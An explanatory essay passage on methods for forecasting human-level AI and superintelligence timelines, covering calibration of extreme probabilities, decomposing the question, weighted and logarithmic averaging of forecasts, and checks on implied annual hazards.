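In 2015 Scott Alexander discussed people who objected that an online calculator offered no probability below 0.01% for dangerous superintelligence within a century. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million. Alexander thought this estimate was absurdly confident. In experiments, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who claimed only a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify one-in-a-million confidence about AI, someone would have to make a million equally difficult predictions and get only about one wrong.

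A tiny probability also commits a person to claims they may not have considered. Alexander's example was genetic engineering. If it has a 1% chance of producing people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and those people would have a 1% chance of inventing AI within the century, this route alone has a probability of one in ten thousand. He accepts extreme probabilities where a reliable model supports them, as with a lottery that has a known number of tickets.

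The constant-hazard model's one-in-a-trillion chance of failure has the same fault. It allows for bad luck if the model is right, but not for the chance that the model is wrong. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 50% chance of superintelligence by 3026 in that case, the forecast falls to 97.5%. The forty periods of 25 years are not independent attempts, because they would all fail if superintelligence is impossible or humans go extinct early.

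Still, high confidence in success is easier to defend over a thousand years than high confidence in failure, because a single project could succeed by any method at any time in that period. Experts have also been famously wrong when they declared a technology impossible or remote. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later. But lists of such mistakes are selective, since they leave out predictions that have held up, such as that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine.

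A figure of 95%, or perhaps 98%, is therefore defensible for 3026. A forecast of 99.9% leaves only a 0.1% chance for impossibility, extinction, a permanent ban and stagnation combined, and any one of them could plausibly deserve more than that. Similarly, a sceptic who is 90% sure that Landgrebe and Smith are right, but would give superintelligence a 90% chance if they are wrong, should still give it a 9% chance overall.

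## Combining the evidence and checking the result

A base rate, a survey and a trend can give very different probabilities for the same year. To get a single forecast, the forecaster can either split the question into parts, estimate each part and calculate the result, or average several complete forecasts.

### Splitting the question into parts

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, introduced The Uncertain Future, a web program that uses a person's own beliefs to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divides the question into four parts. Users judge whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if research continued as usual, how likely a nuclear war or other catastrophe is to interrupt the work, and how much enhanced human intelligence would speed it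 up. For each uncertain quantity, such as how long chips will keep improving or how much computation a model of the brain needs, they enter a probability distribution instead of a single best guess.

The program starts with the dates for ordinary research and adjusts them. The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* explains that the program treats enhancement as if time were running faster. Suppose a user gives human-level AI a 50% chance within 40 years of ordinary research, and enhanced researchers work 1.5 times as fast from year 20. The last 20 years of work then take about 13, so the probability reaches 50% after about 33 years. The program repeats this for a range of possible speed-ups and accounts for the chance that a catastrophe stops research first.

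Rayhawk and colleagues report that the future a user thinks most likely often gets less than half of that user's total probability. A story that depends on five independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, has only a 33% chance of coming true. Splitting the question into parts also helps people see where they disagree. Someone who knows a lot about computers but nothing about nuclear war can use experts' figures for the war and argue about the rest.

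The Uncertain Future's result leaves out anything the program doesn't ask about. The program has no separate question about a ban on AI, or about AI speeding up AI research before it reaches human level. Its forecast also stops in 2070, so it can't give a figure for 2076 or 3026.

The program also treats the user's answers as independent, which The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* says is unrealistic. If a working copy of a brain has to reproduce every neuron, for example, it will need both more computing power and better scans. A user may also be too optimistic about every technology at once. These connections make both very early dates and long stagnation more likely than the program calculates.

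Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a way to estimate the size of this error. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the gap between that AI and a superintelligence that could advance technology by a century in one year, with a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. If the date and the gap are independent, interpolating linearly between his figures gives about a 42% chance of this superintelligence by 2051.

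But Alexander expects the same things to affect both. AI that improves itself would bring the date forward and shorten the gap, and a shortage of computing power would do the opposite. If the earliest dates always came with the shortest gaps, the probability by 2051 would be 53%. His beliefs probably imply a figure somewhere in between, so assuming independence could make the estimate up to 11 percentage points too low.

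### Averaging whole forecasts

The other method takes complete forecasts and gives each a weight. If forecast i gives probability P_i(t) and has weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is

P(t) = Σ w_i × P_i(t)

Ord's 2026 case for "broad timelines" supports this approach. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI for years, and he argues that anyone with a narrow range of dates must think the others are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. He considers it reasonable to mix the distributions of three prominent forecasters who disagree.

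In the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord repeated his forecast, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of about 3 to 100 years. Interpolating between his median and the 100-year point on a logarithmic time scale gives a probability of about 64% by 2051 and 77% by 2076. Linear interpolation gives 56% and 67%. The logarithmic scale suits a long-tailed distribution better, but a median and an interval don't determine the probability for every year in between.

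The main problem with averaging is that no rule sets the weights. People tend to give more weight to whatever impressed them recently, and that can change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Wiblin recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion had shifted back toward shorter timelines.

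### Three forecasters with the same evidence

In this illustrative example, three forecasters accept the same probabilities of human-level AI from the history of AI research, expert surveys and the measured progress of AI systems. The survey and trend figures are round numbers, and the trend figures reflect the view that progress will probably continue.

| Evidence | By 2051 | By 2076 | By 3026 |
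|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 6% | 12% | 73% |
| Surveys | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| Trends | 80% | 88% | 95% |

The forecasters differ only in how much they trust each kind of evidence. One who puts 60% of the weight on the base rate, 30% on surveys and 10% on trends gets (0.60 × 6%) + (0.30 × 45%) + (0.10 × 80%), or about 25%, for 2051. The full results are:

| Weights (base rate / surveys / trends) | By 2051 | By 2076 | By 3026 |
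|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 25% | 36% | 80% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 48% | 61% | 88% |
| 5 / 25 / 70 | 68% | 78% | 93% |

The highest and lowest forecasts are about 42 percentage points apart for 2051, 43 for 2076 and 12 for 3026. Moving a tenth of the weight from the base rate to trends raises the probability for 2051 by more than 7 points but the probability for 3026 by about 2.

Even the 12-point gap between the forecasts for 3026 comes almost entirely from disagreement about how likely human-level AI is to arrive by the end of 2076. If it has not arrived by then, all three forecasters should give it a 66% to 69% chance of arriving by 3026.

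Changing the definition has a large effect on the earliest forecast. Suppose the question is about superintelligence, which arrives ten years after human-level AI, so the forecasters need the human-level figures for 2041 and 2066. The base-rate formula gives 4% and 10% for those years. If surveys give 28% and 60%, and trends give 70% and 85%, the results are:

| Weights | Human-level AI by 2051 | Superintelligence by 2051 | Human-level AI by 2076 | Superintelligence by 2076 |
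|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 25% | 18% | 36% | 32% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 48% | 36% | 61% | 57% |
| 5 / 25 / 70 | 68% | 56% | 78% | 75% |

The 3026 figures hardly change. Counting brain emulation has the opposite pattern, because it raises the 2076 figure more than the 2051 figure. If emulation has a 2% chance by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2076 of succeeding where AI research has failed, as assumed earlier, the forecaster with 20/50/30 weights would go from 36% to 37% for 2051 and from 57% to 62% for 2076.

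### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

All these results come from averaging probabilities, but some forecasters prefer to average odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. These forecasters average two forecasts by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root.

For 2051, the base rate gives a probability of 6% and trends give 80%. The average of the two probabilities is 43%. Forecasters can instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are about 0.064 and 4, so their geometric mean is about 0.51, which converts to a probability of 34%. This is lower than 43% because 6% is further from even odds than 80% is.

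*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method, called logarithmic pooling, as a way to take experts seriously when they give low probabilities. The choice of method makes a large difference when forecasts are extreme. If one person gives superintelligence a 50% chance and another gives it one in a million, averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while logarithmic pooling gives 0.1%. The second result is reasonable only if the sceptic has very good evidence for such a low number.

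*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging log odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose three experts consider whether AI will arrive by 2051, between 2051 and 2076, or after 2076 if at all. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100% even though one of the outcomes must happen. Rescaling the probabilities fixes the total, but then the probability of arrival by 2051 depends on which other questions the experts answered.

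The same essay defends averaging probabilities when one forecast is roughly right and nobody knows which. Commenters replied that averaging odds has done better on Metaculus questions. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that averaging odds beat averaging probabilities when they combined about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. Neither comparison tested forecasts for years as distant as 2051 or 3026.

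The better method probably depends on what the forecaster is combining. People who have each considered all the evidence resemble the forecasters in those tests, so averaging their odds is reasonable. The inputs in the example rest on conflicting assumptions about whether AI resembles past research or whether its recent progress will continue, so averaging probabilities suits them better, since it treats each set of assumptions as possibly correct.

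### Checking anyone's three numbers

A forecaster can make a mistake in any of these steps and still produce three plausible numbers. The most basic check is whether all three describe the same event. Superintelligence as Alexander defines it has about a 42% chance by 2051 if the date and the gap are independent. He also forecasts AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, possibly with a different system in each field. He thinks this will probably take less time, and the same calculation gives it at least a 56% chance by 2051. Using the easier definition for 2051 and the harder one for 3026 would understate how much the probability rises between those years.

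The event Ord forecasts also differs because it includes effects on the world. He told Wiblin that a superintelligence might leave the data centre like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs need, and might take anywhere from six months to twenty years to gain it. The event could therefore happen some years after the first superintelligence exists.

Ord also lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen as a common mistake. A forecast that assumes full-speed development describes what could happen, so it should state that assumption or account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the forecaster with 20/50/30 weights gives a 15% chance that governments stop AI research for ten years. Such a pause would lower the probability of human-level AI by 2051 from 48% to 36%, the figure for 2041 without a pause. The overall probability for 2051 is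 then (0.85 × 48%) + (0.15 × 36%), or about 46%.

The three numbers also imply an annual hazard for each period. If the probability rises from P₁ to P₂ over n years, the average hazard is

h = 1 − ((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))^(1/n)

For human-level AI, the three forecasters' hazards are:

| Weights | Until 2051 | 2051 to 2076 | 2076 to 3026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
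| 5 / 25 / 70 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.11% |

The hazards fall, as they should for someone unsure how hard the problem is. A forecaster who instead gives 50%, 52% and 99% implies a hazard of 2.7% a year until 2051, 0.16% for the next 25 years and 0.41% after that. That forecaster would have to explain why progress nearly stops in 2051 and then speeds up again. A long but temporary ban might explain it, but more likely the forecaster chose each number separately.

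Double counting is hard to detect from the final numbers, so forecasters have to say what evidence each number is based on. Suppose a survey and a trend would each raise a base rate of 6% to 45%. If they are independent evidence, together they justify 91%. If the surveyed experts relied only on the trend, the right answer is still 45%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds more generally that the more information experts have in common, the less reason there is to push their average towards 0% or 100%.

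Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would change their minds. Ord thinks AGI may need new ideas if scaling up AI alone has not produced extremely powerful systems by the early or mid-2030s. In the example, suppose the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036 is 3% according to the base rate, 15% according to surveys and 55% according to trends. If it hasn't arrived by then, the weights on these three sources should change from 20/50/30 to about 26/56/18, because the trends gave the highest probability to something that didn't happen. The probability of human-level AI by 2051 should fall from 48% to about 31%. A forecaster who still says 48% in 2037 should be able to point to new evidence that makes up the difference.
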